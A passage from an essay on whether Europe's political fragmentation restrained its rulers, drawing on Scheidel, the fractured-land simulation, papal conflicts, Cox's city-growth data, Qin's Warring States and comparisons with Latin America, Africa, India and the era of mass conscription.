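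In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to protect Poland's elected monarchy and the veto held by each deputy in the *sejm*, because these institutions kept Poland weak. Russia invaded the year after Polish reformers adopted the constitution of May 1791, which abolished the veto, made the throne hereditary and gave townsmen a limited voice in the *sejm*.

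## Was Europe's division the cause, or something else about Europe?

England, Poland and Prussia all faced dangerous rivals, but only England ended up with a parliament that could fund a war and restrain the king. So rivalry alone can't explain why some rulers shared power. Towns, assemblies, law and the Church might have restrained rulers even in a less divided Europe. To show that division mattered, historians need to know why it lasted and what would have happened without it.

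### Could an empire have reunited Europe?

The historian Walter Scheidel addressed both questions in *Escape from Rome* (2019) by asking how much of the past would have to change to produce a different result. As Koyama explains, Scheidel's rules were to alter as little of real history as possible and not to rely on long chains of hypothetical consequences.

By these rules, Rome's rise was hard to prevent once it was under way. The Republic was at war in about 90 per cent of the years between 410 and 101 BCE, and it conscripted so many citizens and Italian allies that it could replace the armies it lost. It became the only power ever to control the whole Mediterranean coast. The best chance of stopping it was probably in the late fourth century BCE, if Alexander the Great had turned west.

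Scheidel found that no one had such an easy path to a second empire after Rome fell. The emperor Justinian reconquered Italy and North Africa in the sixth century, but invasions and plague soon undid much of his work. The Mongols could beat European armies, but they needed about ten horses for each man and could not have fed that many horses in western Europe. The Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon each provoked a coalition of other states.

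A conqueror would also have found little government to take over. In China, each new dynasty could revive the land tax, but the Roman tax system had disappeared from western Europe. To rebuild the empire, a ruler would have had to create a tax system, break the power of landowning nobles who had their own soldiers, and subdue both the independent cities and a Church with its own authority.

Even if each attempt to unite Europe had little chance of success, one of the many attempts might have succeeded. If eight would-be emperors each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that all of them would fail was only 43 per cent. If each had a 2 per cent chance, it was 85 per cent. Scheidel's conclusion that Europe was very likely to stay divided therefore depends on how small each chance was, which his method can't measure.

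Scheidel then credits division with almost everything that later made Europe rich, including stronger states, overseas exploration and a market for ideas. He argues that a surviving Roman Empire would have resembled Byzantium, its eastern half, which regulated the economy, managed the Church and never developed communes or parliaments. But Byzantium fought powerful neighbours for most of its history, so it may show what an emperor can do when nobles, towns and clergy are weak, even if he faces rival states.

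Koyama thinks Scheidel shows that a lasting European empire was unlikely. He doubts the second half of the argument, about how much division mattered, and wants India and the Middle East treated with the same care. In *The Great Escape*, a review of Scheidel's book, Turchin (2020) argues that counterfactuals are only worth doing with an explicit mathematical model.

### Mountains, farmland and the steppe

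In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues built a model to test the old idea that mountains and seas kept Europe divided. Europe's mountains separate Spain, Italy and France, and its good farmland is scattered among several regions. China is more mountainous, with about 33 per cent of its traditional farming area above 1,000 metres, compared with 6 per cent of Europe. But China's mountains are mostly in the south and west, and they leave a large fertile plain in the north.

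The economists divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about as large as a simple Bronze Age state could defend. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE, and the simulation advances in five-year steps until 1500 CE. Border conflicts are more common in fertile hexagons because they are more worth taking. The winner of a war annexes one hexagon, and border hexagons sometimes break away.

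A state's chance of winning a war depends on its total farm output and on the terrain. On an easy plain, a state with an output of 30 has a 75 per cent chance of conquering one with an output of 10. In very rugged country, the stronger state's chance falls to 25 per cent, the weaker state's chance is about 8 per cent, and two thirds of such wars end without a conquest. A state that wins early has more output for the next war, so one state can quickly come to dominate a large plain.

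The economists measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region and adding up the results. A region ruled by one state scores 1, and a region split equally among four states scores 0.25. Over 30 runs, China passed 0.5 by about the year 500 and came close to 1 by 1500, when Europe was still at about 0.2.

They then changed the map.

| Change to the simulated world | Result |
| --- | --- |
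| All land equally fertile | China unites and Europe stays divided, almost as before |
| No barriers from mountains, climate or sea | China unites first, and an empire from eastern Europe conquers the west a few centuries later |
| Both changes together | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that barriers are enough to explain the difference between China and Europe but are not necessary, since the location of good farmland also makes China unite first. In the second row, which matters more for the fragmentation thesis, scattered farmland delayed a European empire, but without the barriers one eventually arose. Europe's lasting division in this model therefore depended on its mountains, climate and seas.

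The simulation has no alliances and produces nothing like the Mongol Empire. Turchin, reviewing a 2020 version, noted that only one of its 49 simulated unifications of China began near Xi'an, where real ones had most often started. In the later version, some unifications begin there once the model includes the grasslands to the north and the easily worked soils nearby.

Turchin thinks those grasslands were the main cause. The Eurasian steppe supported nomads who were superb mounted archers, and the farming societies beside it had to unite to resist them. All but one of China's unifications began in the north or north-west, near the steppe, although the Yangtze delta had better farmland. Western Europe, South-East Asia and southern India were far from the steppe, and none of them repeatedly produced huge empires.

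Chiu Yu Ko, Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng turned this idea into a formal model in 2018. A severe threat from one direction favours a single empire, because an army on that frontier protects everyone behind it and the whole region can share the cost. Weaker threats from several directions favour several states, since each can keep its capital and army near its own frontier. They also found that Europe had wars more often than China, but the most devastating wars before modern times were in China.

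If geography kept Europe divided, as these explanations hold, then free institutions did not cause the division, and the thesis does not have cause and effect backwards. But geography could also have made Europeans richer or freer in other ways. A broken coastline that makes conquest harder also provides harbours and cheap shipping, which would help merchants under any government. The simulation can predict borders, but it does not model how rulers treated their subjects.

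### Popes against emperors

Geography also doesn't explain why Germany and Italy broke into so many small states while England and France became large kingdoms. The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse attributes much of this to the popes. The Holy Roman emperors ruled Germany and claimed northern Italy, and in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries they also tried to control Sicily, which would have surrounded the pope's lands. Grzymala-Busse (2023) recounts in *Tilly Goes to Church* how popes excommunicated emperors, paid for armies and declared crusades against them. The papacy sold Henry III of England the right to invade Sicily for 90,000 pounds, and when he couldn't pay, it chose Charles of Anjou to invade instead.

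While the emperors fought in Italy, princes and cities at home took over their powers. The popes needed England to stay neutral and usually wanted France as an ally, so they left the English and French kings alone or helped them. Papal policy therefore broke up the empire that might have dominated Europe's rival states, and also strengthened some of those states.

To test this, Grzymala-Busse divided western Christian Europe into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres and counted the state borders crossing each one. Between 1000 and 1350, each additional papal conflict was associated with about 0.14 to 0.21 more borders in a square, from a baseline of about two. Wars between secular rulers showed no such pattern. After 1450 she could not separate the effect of papal conflicts from that of Protestantism, because nearly all of those conflicts were about the Reformation.

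Grzymala-Busse rejects the idea that the popes picked fights where rulers were already weak. She argues that they openly targeted the ruler they feared most, and that the Empire fragmented only after their campaign intensified in the late twelfth century. In *Why Was Central Europe Characterized by Political Fragmentation?*, the political scientist Jonathan Doucette (2024) supports her on the timing, finding that the Empire was about as divided as other European states until Frederick II died in 1250. Local rulers and towns then became much more independent there than elsewhere, and the gap lasted into modern times. But the timing also fits a simpler explanation, that Frederick's dynasty collapsed and nobody had enough authority to replace it.

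Papal conflict complicates the fragmentation thesis because it was also associated with more self-governing towns. If the popes' wars both divided the Empire and freed its cities, divided regions would have had freer cities even if division itself did nothing to free them.

### Divided power inside each state

Doucette and his fellow political scientist Jørgen Møller argue that the Church helped divide power within states as well as between them. After Charlemagne's empire collapsed in the ninth century, a monastic reform movement that began at the abbey of Cluny in Burgundy challenged lay rulers' control of the Church. They say it also encouraged townsmen to govern themselves. A medieval king therefore had to deal with organized clergy, nobles and townsmen at home as well as rival kings abroad. Grzymala-Busse agrees that the Church spread habits of self-government, but she thinks the popes'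 wars came first and gave towns the chance to govern themselves.

The Church also supplied methods for sharing power. New Rambler Review's *Inventing a State?* credits Møller and Doucette with showing that many of the techniques of medieval government appeared in the Church before secular rulers copied them. For example, church councils developed the idea that a representative could bind the people who sent him, and English kings later used it to raise taxes.

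If this view is right, rivalry mattered mainly because it strengthened groups that were already organized. These groups also helped keep Europe divided, since a conqueror would have had to defeat them one by one. Division between states and division within them then supported each other, so it is misleading to ask which came first.

Cox tried to measure how the two worked together. He treated cities growing in step with their neighbours as a sign of free trade, and those of Western Europe did so after the twelfth century. London's population, for example, rose and fell with those of other English cities after 1200. In an empire, a capital might instead grow by taking resources from other cities. Istanbul's population had no clear relation to those of other cities in Anatolia.

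Within Western Europe, he compared cities before and after they gained representation. Cities grew about 10 per cent faster after becoming self-governing, and about 16 per cent faster after their realm gained a parliament. A parliament also made a city's growth about 50 per cent more sensitive to growth nearby. Between 1200 and 1500, cities in realms without a parliament showed no such sensitivity.

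A parliament strengthened the link between cities' growth rates only if it controlled taxes. In France, the link tripled during the two centuries in which the Estates General could block new taxes, and became small again after it lost that power. Cox found only weak links in Poland, where the parliament, the *sejm*, was easily blocked.

Cox's most important result for the fragmentation thesis concerns cities whose princes ruled without parliaments. These cities grew in step with nearby cities that had parliaments, but did not respond to the growth of cities in general. Cox infers that the princes had to match their neighbours' lighter tolls and rules to keep their own cities' trade, as his model of tolls predicts. In an undivided Europe, they would have had no such neighbours. But Cox measured the size of cities, not what princes charged, and the same pattern could appear if a prince changed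 nothing and his town sold more wool to a booming neighbour.

Many of Cox's comparisons also hold constant whatever a region's cities had in common in a given century, including the number of routes merchants could choose from, so they are better evidence that parliaments mattered than that division did. The results also depend on how he counts parliaments. Cox counts a realm as parliamentary if an assembly met at least once in a century. The political scientist Carles Boix used similar data but counted how often assemblies met, and concluded that assemblies had no effect on growth. Cox objects that kings called parliaments more often when they were at war, so frequent meetings need not mean a stronger parliament.

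Cox argues that merchants wanted votes even when they could leave, because in a bad enough crisis a prince would seize the warehouses and machines they could not take with them. Merchants could also choose between local authorities that competed for their trade within a single kingdom. English tolls were usually below 1 per cent of a good's price, while tolls on Ottoman caravan routes were generally 5 per cent. One reason is that many English towns owned the right to collect their own tolls, and traders could avoid those that charged too much.

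### What division cost

More rulers along a trade route can mean higher tolls. Suppose merchants send 100 shipments down a river when passage is free, and one fewer for each unit of toll. A single ruler earns most by charging 50, which leaves 50 shipments and a revenue of 2,500. If four lords each hold a stretch of the river and set their tolls separately, each will charge 20. The total toll is 80, only 20 shipments remain, and the lords together collect 1,600. Both they and the merchants would be better off with one ruler. Each lord charges too much because, when his toll drives a shipment away, most of the lost revenue would have gone to the other three.

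Epstein argued against fragmentation because divided authority filled Europe with internal tariffs and gave towns and lords privileges that only a stronger state could remove. Divided authority also produced too little shared defence. Every lord on a road gained if someone cleared it of bandits, so each preferred to leave the expense to the others.

In *Before and Beyond Divergence* (2011), Rosenthal and the historian of China R. Bin Wong added the harm done by war. European rulers taxed heavily to fight one another, and their armies destroyed farms, workshops and trade. China's emperors ruled a large internal market that was peaceful for long periods, and they usually kept its tolls low. Cox accepts that Chinese tolls were usually low, but he points out that a single ruler could also damage the whole market. After 1368 the first Ming emperor banned sea travel, restricted merchants' movements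 and destroyed the leading merchant families of the lower Yangtze.

Rosenthal and Wong think division eventually helped Europe, but by accident. War made the countryside dangerous, so manufacturers moved behind city walls. Labour was expensive there compared with capital, which gave them a reason to use machines. In this account, Europe could have grown rich from its rivalries even if they had never made any ruler less arbitrary.

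The costs of division may also explain why the benefits took so long to appear. The linked growth Cox describes began around 1200, but incomes in north-western Europe did not pull ahead until about 1500, and the gap became dramatic only with the Industrial Revolution. Cox blames the delay on war, selfish town oligarchies and the lack of insurance against bad harvests, among other things. That is plausible, but over three to six centuries other causes could also have raised incomes.

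### Tests that could separate the explanations

If division alone restrained rulers, a prince with close rivals would give better treatment to people who could leave than a prince without close rivals would, whether or not he had a parliament. The Livorno charter fits this prediction, since no parliament made the grand duke of Tuscany issue it, but Louis XIV's treatment of the Huguenots does not.

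If division worked mainly by spreading reforms, a prince should lower his tolls after a nearby rival accepts a parliament, and feel free to raise them if that parliament disappears. Historians could test this more directly with toll registers from neighbouring territories than with city sizes. They would also need to know which routes merchants could switch between, because rivals on parallel routes should push tolls down, while rivals along one river should push them up.

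If towns, estates and the Church were the main restraint on rulers, they should still have restrained a ruler after his rivals had gone. A good test would be to study a region that lost its independence but kept its assemblies and courts. If its new ruler respected them only while he feared a foreign invasion, rivalry mattered more than this explanation allows, but if he also respected them during long periods of safety, rivalry mattered less.

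If Europe benefited by accident, as Rosenthal and Wong argue, machines should have spread fastest where war had driven manufacturing into expensive cities, even under harsh rulers. Manufacturers would have had less reason to use machines where the countryside was safe, even if rulers there were restrained.

Evidence from Europe alone can't show whether division restrained its rulers, because its many states, self-governing towns and independent Church all grew out of the same collapse of central power. Turchin adds that Europe has countless unique features, so an explanation that applies only there can't be tested. The most useful comparisons are with regions that had several lasting states but few self-governing towns and no independent Church. If rulers there also competed to treat their subjects better, it is more likely that division restrained rulers in Europe.

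## What did rivalry between states produce outside Europe?

For more than four centuries before 221 BCE, the states of ancient China fought, traded, made alliances and employed one another's exiles. They had no independent church and no self-governing towns. Their history suggests that rivalry alone does not restrain rulers, because Qin, the state that won, counted, taxed and conscripted its people more thoroughly than any European king could before the French Revolution.

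### How Qin organized its people for war

In the older Chinese order, each duke gave fiefs to his ministers, who passed them on to their sons, kept the taxes and commanded their own soldiers. A duke needed his ministers' support to go to war, as a medieval king needed his barons'. As wars became more frequent, some dukes instead set up counties under magistrates they could appoint and dismiss.

The economist Joy Chen (2024), in *State Formation and Bureaucratization*, studied where the powerful states of Jin and Chu used fiefs and where they used counties. A district beside a militarily strong neighbour was about 40 per cent more likely to be a fief. Chen argues that a threatened ruler gives land to a lord because the lord will fight hard to keep it. A ruler planning an attack prefers an agent he can dismiss, who has to march even if he gains little from the campaign. After a district became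 a county, distant attacks in the surrounding area rose by about a quarter. The records don't show which districts sent the soldiers, so Chen has to infer this from distance. If the inference is right, rulers shared power with lords when they needed to defend a frontier, and had a reason to take it back when they wanted to expand.

The nobles also destroyed one another. In 514 BCE six ministerial families in Jin exterminated two others, whose estates became ten counties. Rulers increasingly filled offices with *shi*, educated men who often had no land or soldiers of their own and so had little to bargain with.

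Qin came late to these reforms. It lost a large, strategic stretch of land to its neighbour Wei between 419 and 385 BCE, according to the political scientist Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004). Qin's duke then invited advisers from other states, and Shang Yang, who had worked in Wei, was one of those who came. From 356 BCE he reorganized Qin, largely by applying other states' methods more thoroughly than they had.

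The state first had to know who lived where. Qin had begun to register households in 375 BCE, which allowed officials to demand taxes and soldiers directly from each family. The state gave land to every registered man so that he would produce something it could tax, and then took almost everything above subsistence. One estimate puts the burden at nearly two thirds of a household's output, though Hui notes that nobody has systematically calculated the total.

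Registration alone would not stop people from hiding or running away. The historian Sima Qian, writing around 100 BCE, reports that Shang Yang put households into groups of five and ten and made them answer for one another's crimes. Anyone who failed to report a criminal faced execution, while an informer earned the same reward as a soldier who had beheaded an enemy. The state thus had informers in every village without paying for police.

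Qin conscripted all its men. Success in battle brought land, honours and servants, while soldiers who deserted or surrendered faced torture or death. Nobles who had won no military merit lost their rank. A brave peasant could rise, but he owed his new position entirely to the state. Qin also removed the nobility from government and put appointed officials in charge of prefectures and counties. With no lord between the ruler and each household, nobody could refuse him men or money on the people's behalf.

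Shang Yang tried to flee Qin in 338 BCE, after its duke died and Shang Yang's enemies accused him of treason. In Sima Qian's account, an innkeeper turned him away because Shang Yang's own law punished anyone who lodged a guest without papers. He reached Wei, but its people hated him for seizing their general at a peace meeting and feared Qin, so they sent him back, and he was killed. The innkeeper may be a legend, but Wei returned a fugitive to a stronger power, as Gibbon said Rome's client kings would.

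### How Qin conquered its rivals

Other states seldom united against Qin the way European states later united against Louis XIV and Napoleon. Hui counts 95 wars involving great powers between 356 and 221 BCE. Qin started 51 of them and won 47 of those, but its expansion provoked only eight allied responses. In 27 of the 95 wars, Qin's six main rivals attacked one another.

Qin worked to keep its rivals divided. In 312 BCE it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with the state of Qi. He accepted, but Qin gave him only 6. He attacked angrily and lost 600 *li* of his own. When the army of Zhao held out for two years, Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to have Zhao's best general dismissed, and then crushed the army in 260 BCE. Qin also slaughtered defeated soldiers so that its enemies could not recover. By 257 BCE it held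 about half of the territory in the system, and between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered the six remaining states.

Those states had also set up counties and appointed officials in order to survive, so Qin could absorb them more easily by taking over their working administrations.

Hui thinks Europe avoided the same outcome largely because its kings were worse at governing. They hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold public offices, methods she calls "self-weakening expedients". France and the Habsburgs were so often close to bankruptcy that neither could decisively defeat the other. Even Napoleon, who had universal conscription, relied on allies for half of the 600,000 men he sent against Russia in 1812. Qin reportedly raised 600,000 men from its own subjects alone to invade Chu, although all the Warring States together had only about 20 million people, fewer than France's 25 million.

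If Hui is right, weak administration forced European kings to depend on lenders and office-holders and also stopped them from conquering one another. Division and restraint would then share a cause, and the fragmentation thesis would be partly wrong to say that one produced the other. More capable kings might have ended both. But it is hard to tell which methods weaken a state without already knowing which states lost. Loans ruined the Habsburgs but helped Britain defeat France. Hui answers that British credit was different because the government could draw directly on the wealth of its whole population, which suggests that poor tax collection was more dangerous than borrowing.

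The sociologist Dingxin Zhao puts more weight on who could oppose the state. In *The Confucian-Legalist State* (2015), he argues that long, inconclusive wars produced centralized government because they kept pushing rulers to look for more efficient ways to fight. Marginal Revolution's *The Confucian-Legalist State* (2016) summarizes his contrast with the West, where states, churches, aristocracies and urban merchants were independent sources of power. In early China only the state and the aristocracy had much power, so little remained to check the state once war had ruined the aristocrats.

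Zhao and Hui disagree less than they appear to in their debate, since both think early centralization helped political power dominate economic power. Lü Buwei's career illustrates this. He was a rich merchant who financed a minor Qin prince and served as chief minister after the prince became king. But he had no merchants' assembly or self-governing city to support him when the next king dismissed and banished him, and he killed himself in 235 BCE.

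### What scholars and peasants gained

Some of the fragmentation thesis's predictions came true in China. Scholars travelled from court to court looking for work, and so many rival doctrines flourished that the Chinese later called them the Hundred Schools of Thought. Followers of the philosopher Mencius held that a tyrant was no longer a true king, so killing him was not regicide.

Rulers also competed for ordinary people. The *Mencius* describes a king of Wei who moved grain to districts hit by famine and complained that his neighbours' populations still did not shrink and his own did not grow. A chapter of the *Book of Lord Shang*, a collection attributed to Shang Yang but partly written after his death, recommends luring farmers from neighbouring states to Qin with land, houses and exemption from military service for three generations. Qin's existing inhabitants would fight while the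 newcomers farmed. It is unclear whether Qin adopted the plan, but it closely resembles Catherine the Great's treatment of her German colonists and serfs.

In *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, Hui identifies three bargains between rulers and subjects in this period. Peasants received land in return for taxes and service, states published laws meant to bind rulers as well as subjects, and scholars could speak freely. In a later chapter, *China's Buried Liberal Order*, Hui adds that rulers set up grain stores and provided disaster relief, because starving peasants could neither pay taxes nor fight. She sees these as early rights of citizenship.

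"Rights" is probably too strong a word. A peasant who received a field from Qin and handed over most of the harvest ate better than a landless one, but he could not refuse the tax. Published law made punishment more predictable, but no court or assembly could stop the ruler from changing the law. The scholars had more freedom because they could leave, but they also advised rulers on how to control everyone else. Competition for talent brought Shang Yang to Qin and later brought Li Si from Chu to help plan the final conquests.

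In 237 BCE the king of Qin ordered foreign advisers to leave, and Li Si persuaded him to keep them by arguing that they would otherwise strengthen his enemies. By 213 BCE Qin had no rivals left, so that argument no longer applied. That year Li Si proposed burning the other states' histories and privately owned copies of the philosophers' works. He also proposed executing anyone who used the past to criticize the present, along with their family. Historians doubt that officials destroyed as much as later writers claimed.

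Subjects could no longer hold the ruler to these concessions, because only his need for support had upheld them. This partly bears out Kant's fear that peace might come before subjects had institutions to restrain their ruler. But peasants often paid less under a secure emperor than they had under a threatened king, though they had no more say. Qin's demands provoked rebellions that destroyed the dynasty by 206 BCE, and the Han emperors who followed cut the tax on harvests to a fifteenth and later to a thirtieth. Later dynasties also kept grain stores, partly because famine could cause revolts.

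### Wars against rivals and wars against rebels

China still had plenty of war after Qin. Dincecco and Wang (2018), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run*, counted 856 land conflicts in Europe and 1,468 in China between 1000 and 1799. Most of the European conflicts were between states, while more than 65 per cent of the Chinese conflicts were rebellions and civil wars. Europe had an average of nearly 85 states in these centuries, while China had an average of 1.5. Over 80 per cent of China's fighting against foreign enemies was with nomads from the steppe.

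Dincecco and Wang explain the political consequences with a model of a ruler who needs taxes from a wealthy elite. Suppose the elite's loyalty is worth 10 to him and he loses 6 by granting it a parliament. If the elite will go abroad when he refuses, he grants the parliament and keeps 4, since refusing would leave him with nothing. If the elite has nowhere to go, he refuses and keeps all 10. He would still refuse if its loyalty were worth 100, so in this model people gain nothing from a ruler's need for their support, however great, unless they can leave.

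The model leaves out rebellion, although regional elites led over 20 per cent of the Chinese conflicts in the data. Emperors responded to that threat mainly with force. The Ming dynasty built more than 500 garrisons, many of them where rebellions had been common. But during the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, the Qing emperor needed the gentry's money. In return he enlarged the local school quotas, which gave their sons a better chance of entering the civil service. This bargain tied the gentry to the state but gave them no control over it.

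Dincecco and Wang's contrast fits the centuries after 1000 better than it fits the Warring States, which their data do not cover. Those states were numerous, faced enemies in several directions and could rarely stop a scholar from leaving, so the model would predict some political representation, but none developed a parliament. *Why Didn't China Give Birth to Democracy?*, from The Scholar's Stage, objects more generally that categories taken from Western history sometimes fit China poorly. The distinction between civil and foreign war is one example, since rebels who held territory for years could also compete for subjects.

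### Latin America, Africa and India

Latin American states had rivals after independence, but their governments often didn't need their own people's money to fight them. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argues in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that these states fought mostly limited wars and paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties. A government that can borrow in London and tax goods at its ports has little reason to survey estates or offer landowners a vote on taxes. Centeno contrasts the strong states that total war produced in Europe with the weak, indebted ones in Latin America.

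Paraguay was an exception. It mobilized almost everyone it could against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870 and lost a large part of its population, but its dictator conceded nothing. Dincecco and Wang cite a study by Cameron Thies, which found that military rivalry, though not war itself, strengthened Latin American states in the twentieth century. Centeno's cases therefore show that rivalry may do little when rulers have another source of money, but not that Latin Americans would have won rights if their rulers had taxed them more.

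In much of Africa before colonial rule, people were scarce and land was plentiful. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argues in *States and Power in Africa* (2000) that this made territory expensive to control and hardly worth conquering. Unhappy subjects could often move beyond a ruler's reach, which gave them some protection, and Dincecco and Wang note that local elites could use the option of leaving to bargain. But rulers who could not keep people from leaving could not tax them regularly, so they had less reason to build lasting institutions that subjects might have come to control.

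Rulers also competed for scarce people by capturing them. Raiders took slaves rather than land, and the Atlantic trade gave them buyers. Because people were scarce, farmers were valuable to their chiefs and also worth kidnapping. Domar found the same pattern in Russia, except that in Africa the coercion came from rivals as well as from people's own lords. Africa is vast and varied, and Herbst's argument fits densely settled kingdoms such as Rwanda less well.

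India had rival states, rich merchants and heavy military spending. After the Mughal Empire weakened in the early eighteenth century, its successors and the British East India Company fought one another for about a hundred years. Mysore, in the south, faced the Marathas, Hyderabad and the Company. Haidar Ali, a soldier who took power there in 1761, and his son Tipu Sultan trained infantry in the European style. To pay for their army, they replaced many of the local chiefs who had collected taxes with salaried officials, and ran state monopolies in goods such as sandalwood. Tipu also deported thousands of people whose loyalty he doubted.

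Mysore's rulers needed money as urgently as any in Europe, but they raised it by removing the people who might have bargained with them, much as Frederick William did in Brandenburg. Four decades may have been too short for other groups to organize. The East India Company killed Tipu in 1799 and took much of his territory, and the Indians it conquered elected no members of Britain's powerful parliament.

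### Does the defenders' reply save the thesis?

These comparisons can show that rivalry is not enough to restrain rulers, but not how much it contributed in Europe, because there are only a handful of cases and they differ in religion, technology, geography and much else. The later cases are also not independent tests. Spruyt (2007), in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, points out that states outside Europe formed under strong outside pressure and much faster than European states. Comparisons within one system, such as Chen's between counties and fiefs, avoid many of these differences but are limited to narrower questions.

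Defenders of the thesis can reply that the other regions lacked something Europe had, such as stable borders, since Qin did conquer its rivals. But by Hui's dates, the ancient Chinese system lasted 435 years (656 to 221 BCE) and the early modern European one 320 (1495 to 1815). A Chinese observer in 350 BCE would have had good reason to think the division permanent. If the thesis covers only systems that no state ever conquers, people living in one cannot know whether it applies to them until the rivalry is over.

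The reply that China lacked self-governing towns and assemblies is more persuasive, and it agrees with Zhao's explanation. But it changes the thesis to the claim that competition strengthens subjects who are already organized to refuse a ruler's demands, which also follows from Doucette and Møller's account of Europe. Where subjects are not organized in this way, competition may strengthen the ruler instead. Europe's division would still matter, but it would no longer be the main reason for restraint.

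Even the revised claim needs a further condition, which is that a ruler's subjects can bargain with him together. The Scholar's Stage's *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe* describes how massed infantry replaced small aristocratic forces in all three places while governments centralized and the number of states fell. Unlike ancient China, sixteenth-century Japan had a largely self-governing merchant city, Sakai, and armed Buddhist organizations that ruled territory. The warlord Oda Nobunaga forced Sakai to submit in 1569 and the temple-fortress at Osaka to surrender in 1580, after a ten-year war. In 1588 his successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, ordered farmers' weapons confiscated. Sakai's merchants had money and the Osaka temple had soldiers, but they had no common assembly through which they could bargain with a warlord, as English townsmen and landowners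 could with their king.

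## Does total war favour free states or totalitarian ones?

In a total war, a state mobilizes most of its economy and population. Qin came close to this in the third century BCE, but the great powers of modern Europe did it only in the two world wars, when governments needed almost everyone to fight, work or pay. If rulers make concessions to people they need, ordinary people should have gained a great deal from these wars. In many countries they did win the vote, and governments taxed the rich far more heavily. But the same wars also favoured governments that could send people to the front or the factory without asking them, and Stalin's Soviet Union came out of the second a superpower.

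### What mass armies won for ordinary people

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski made the hopeful argument in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that a society tends to become more equal when its state uses a larger share of the population in war. He called this share the military participation ratio. A few expensively armed warriors can live off everyone else, but a state that needs masses of infantry has to keep their loyalty, as in the contrast between bronze and iron weapons. Hariri and Wingender note in *A new data set on arms technology adoption* that Andreski thought cheap rifles had made mass conscription possible, which encouraged governments to extend political rights. They add that tanks and aircraft later weakened this pressure.

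Rifles alone could not produce armies of millions. Soldiers can walk to a battle, but somebody has to carry their food and ammunition, and an army that lives off the land soon eats everything within reach. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways removed this limit. In their data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, the average wartime army had 95,000 men in the seventeenth century, about 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. Because populations also grew, the average share of the population under arms stayed just below 2 per cent for three centuries, then rose to 3.4 per cent in the twentieth.

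That share rose by about 2 percentage points after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war. It fell by about as much after 1970, when accurate cruise missiles began to let states hit distant targets without sending an army. It did not clearly rise after the French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the nation in arms. Napoleon let wealthy conscripts pay for substitutes, and apart from Prussia, the great powers made conscription universal only from the late 1860s. But the evidence on railways depends heavily on the two world wars, and the great powers have fought few wars since 1970 that could test the effect of missiles.

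A ruler who needs a large army could offer soldiers money instead of the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, suggest that he gives them the vote because it is hard to take back. In their model, a rich elite needs conscripts to fight hard, but officers cannot fully observe who is doing so. The elite therefore has to promise a reward that the soldiers believe they will receive.

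Suppose pensions for the soldiers would cost the elite 30, and the vote would cost it 40, because poor voters would tax the rich. Losing the war would cost the elite 80, so either reward is worth offering. If the elite breaks its promise, the soldiers will not fight in the next war, and the elite will lose it. Just after the fighting stops, the chance of another war is 60 per cent, so breaking the promise would cost the elite an expected 48, and it would keep either promise. Later the chance falls to 25 per cent. Cancelling the pensions would then save 30 and cost an expected 20, so the elite would cancel them. Soldiers who foresee this will not fight for pensions, but they will fight for the vote, because by then the elite can no longer withdraw it.

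If the elite would lose 200 in a defeat, even a 25 per cent chance of war puts an expected 50 at stake. It would therefore keep paying the pensions, and because the soldiers would believe this, it would never have to grant the vote. If it would lose only 20, it would rather be defeated than concede anything. The model thus predicts that a moderate foreign threat leads to democracy, while an extreme one leads to welfare without political power.

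Ticchi and Vindigni think this explains why Germany and Britain differed. Germany had open borders and powerful neighbours, and in the 1880s Bismarck introduced insurance against sickness and accidents, then pensions, while real power stayed with the Prussian elite. The sea made Britain safer, and in 1918 it increased the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million. But Ticchi and Vindigni don't measure the threat to either country independently of the outcome there. Bismarck's insurance also took very little from the rich. And in 1917 the Kaiser promised Prussians an equal vote after the war, so even Germany's rulers eventually found that welfare was not enough.

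### Did the poor win the vote or did rulers grant it?

The best evidence that conscription helped extend the vote comes from *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018), which studied countries that had not yet given all men the vote. Without conscription, the chance that a country would extend the vote to poorer men in a given year was about 1.5 per cent, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent during a war. Conscription did not make countries more likely to extend the vote to women alone, which is what we would expect if military service was the reason, since hardly any state conscripted women.

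These figures come from only 47 extensions of the vote, so the wartime estimate must depend on few cases. Ingesson and colleagues also found that conscription did not make a country more likely to become a democracy or less likely to suffer a coup. They count a country as a democracy if free elections decide who governs. The right to vote may by itself give people little say in that decision. The Soviet constitution of 1936 gave every adult the vote, but elections offered only one candidate.

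In *Conquered or Granted?*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (2009) tested the rival idea that people without the vote forced governments to grant it. He used data from around the world since the first representative institutions, and treated riots and strikes as signs that the excluded might revolt. He concluded that the poorer classes had fought their way into the electorate, while women mostly gained the vote when parties competed for their support. Neither the size of a country's army nor its growth in the following year made any difference to whether the vote was extended.

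Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked at revolutions in neighbouring countries because unrest at home may have causes that also lead to reform. Between 1820 and 1938, each additional revolutionary event in Europe raised the odds of a voting reform in neighbouring countries by 75 per cent. They also found some evidence that war prompted reform.

Przeworski's result counts against Andreski's simplest claim, that bigger armies bring more rights. It is compatible with the finding on conscription, because army size includes both volunteers in barracks and conscripts under fire. Fear of revolution and the need for soldiers can also coincide, as they did in Germany in 1918, when sailors and soldiers mutinied and the Kaiser fell. But if returning soldiers were the main threat, conscription should have led to broader democratic reform just after wars, and Ingesson and colleagues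 found no sign of that.

### The conscription of wealth

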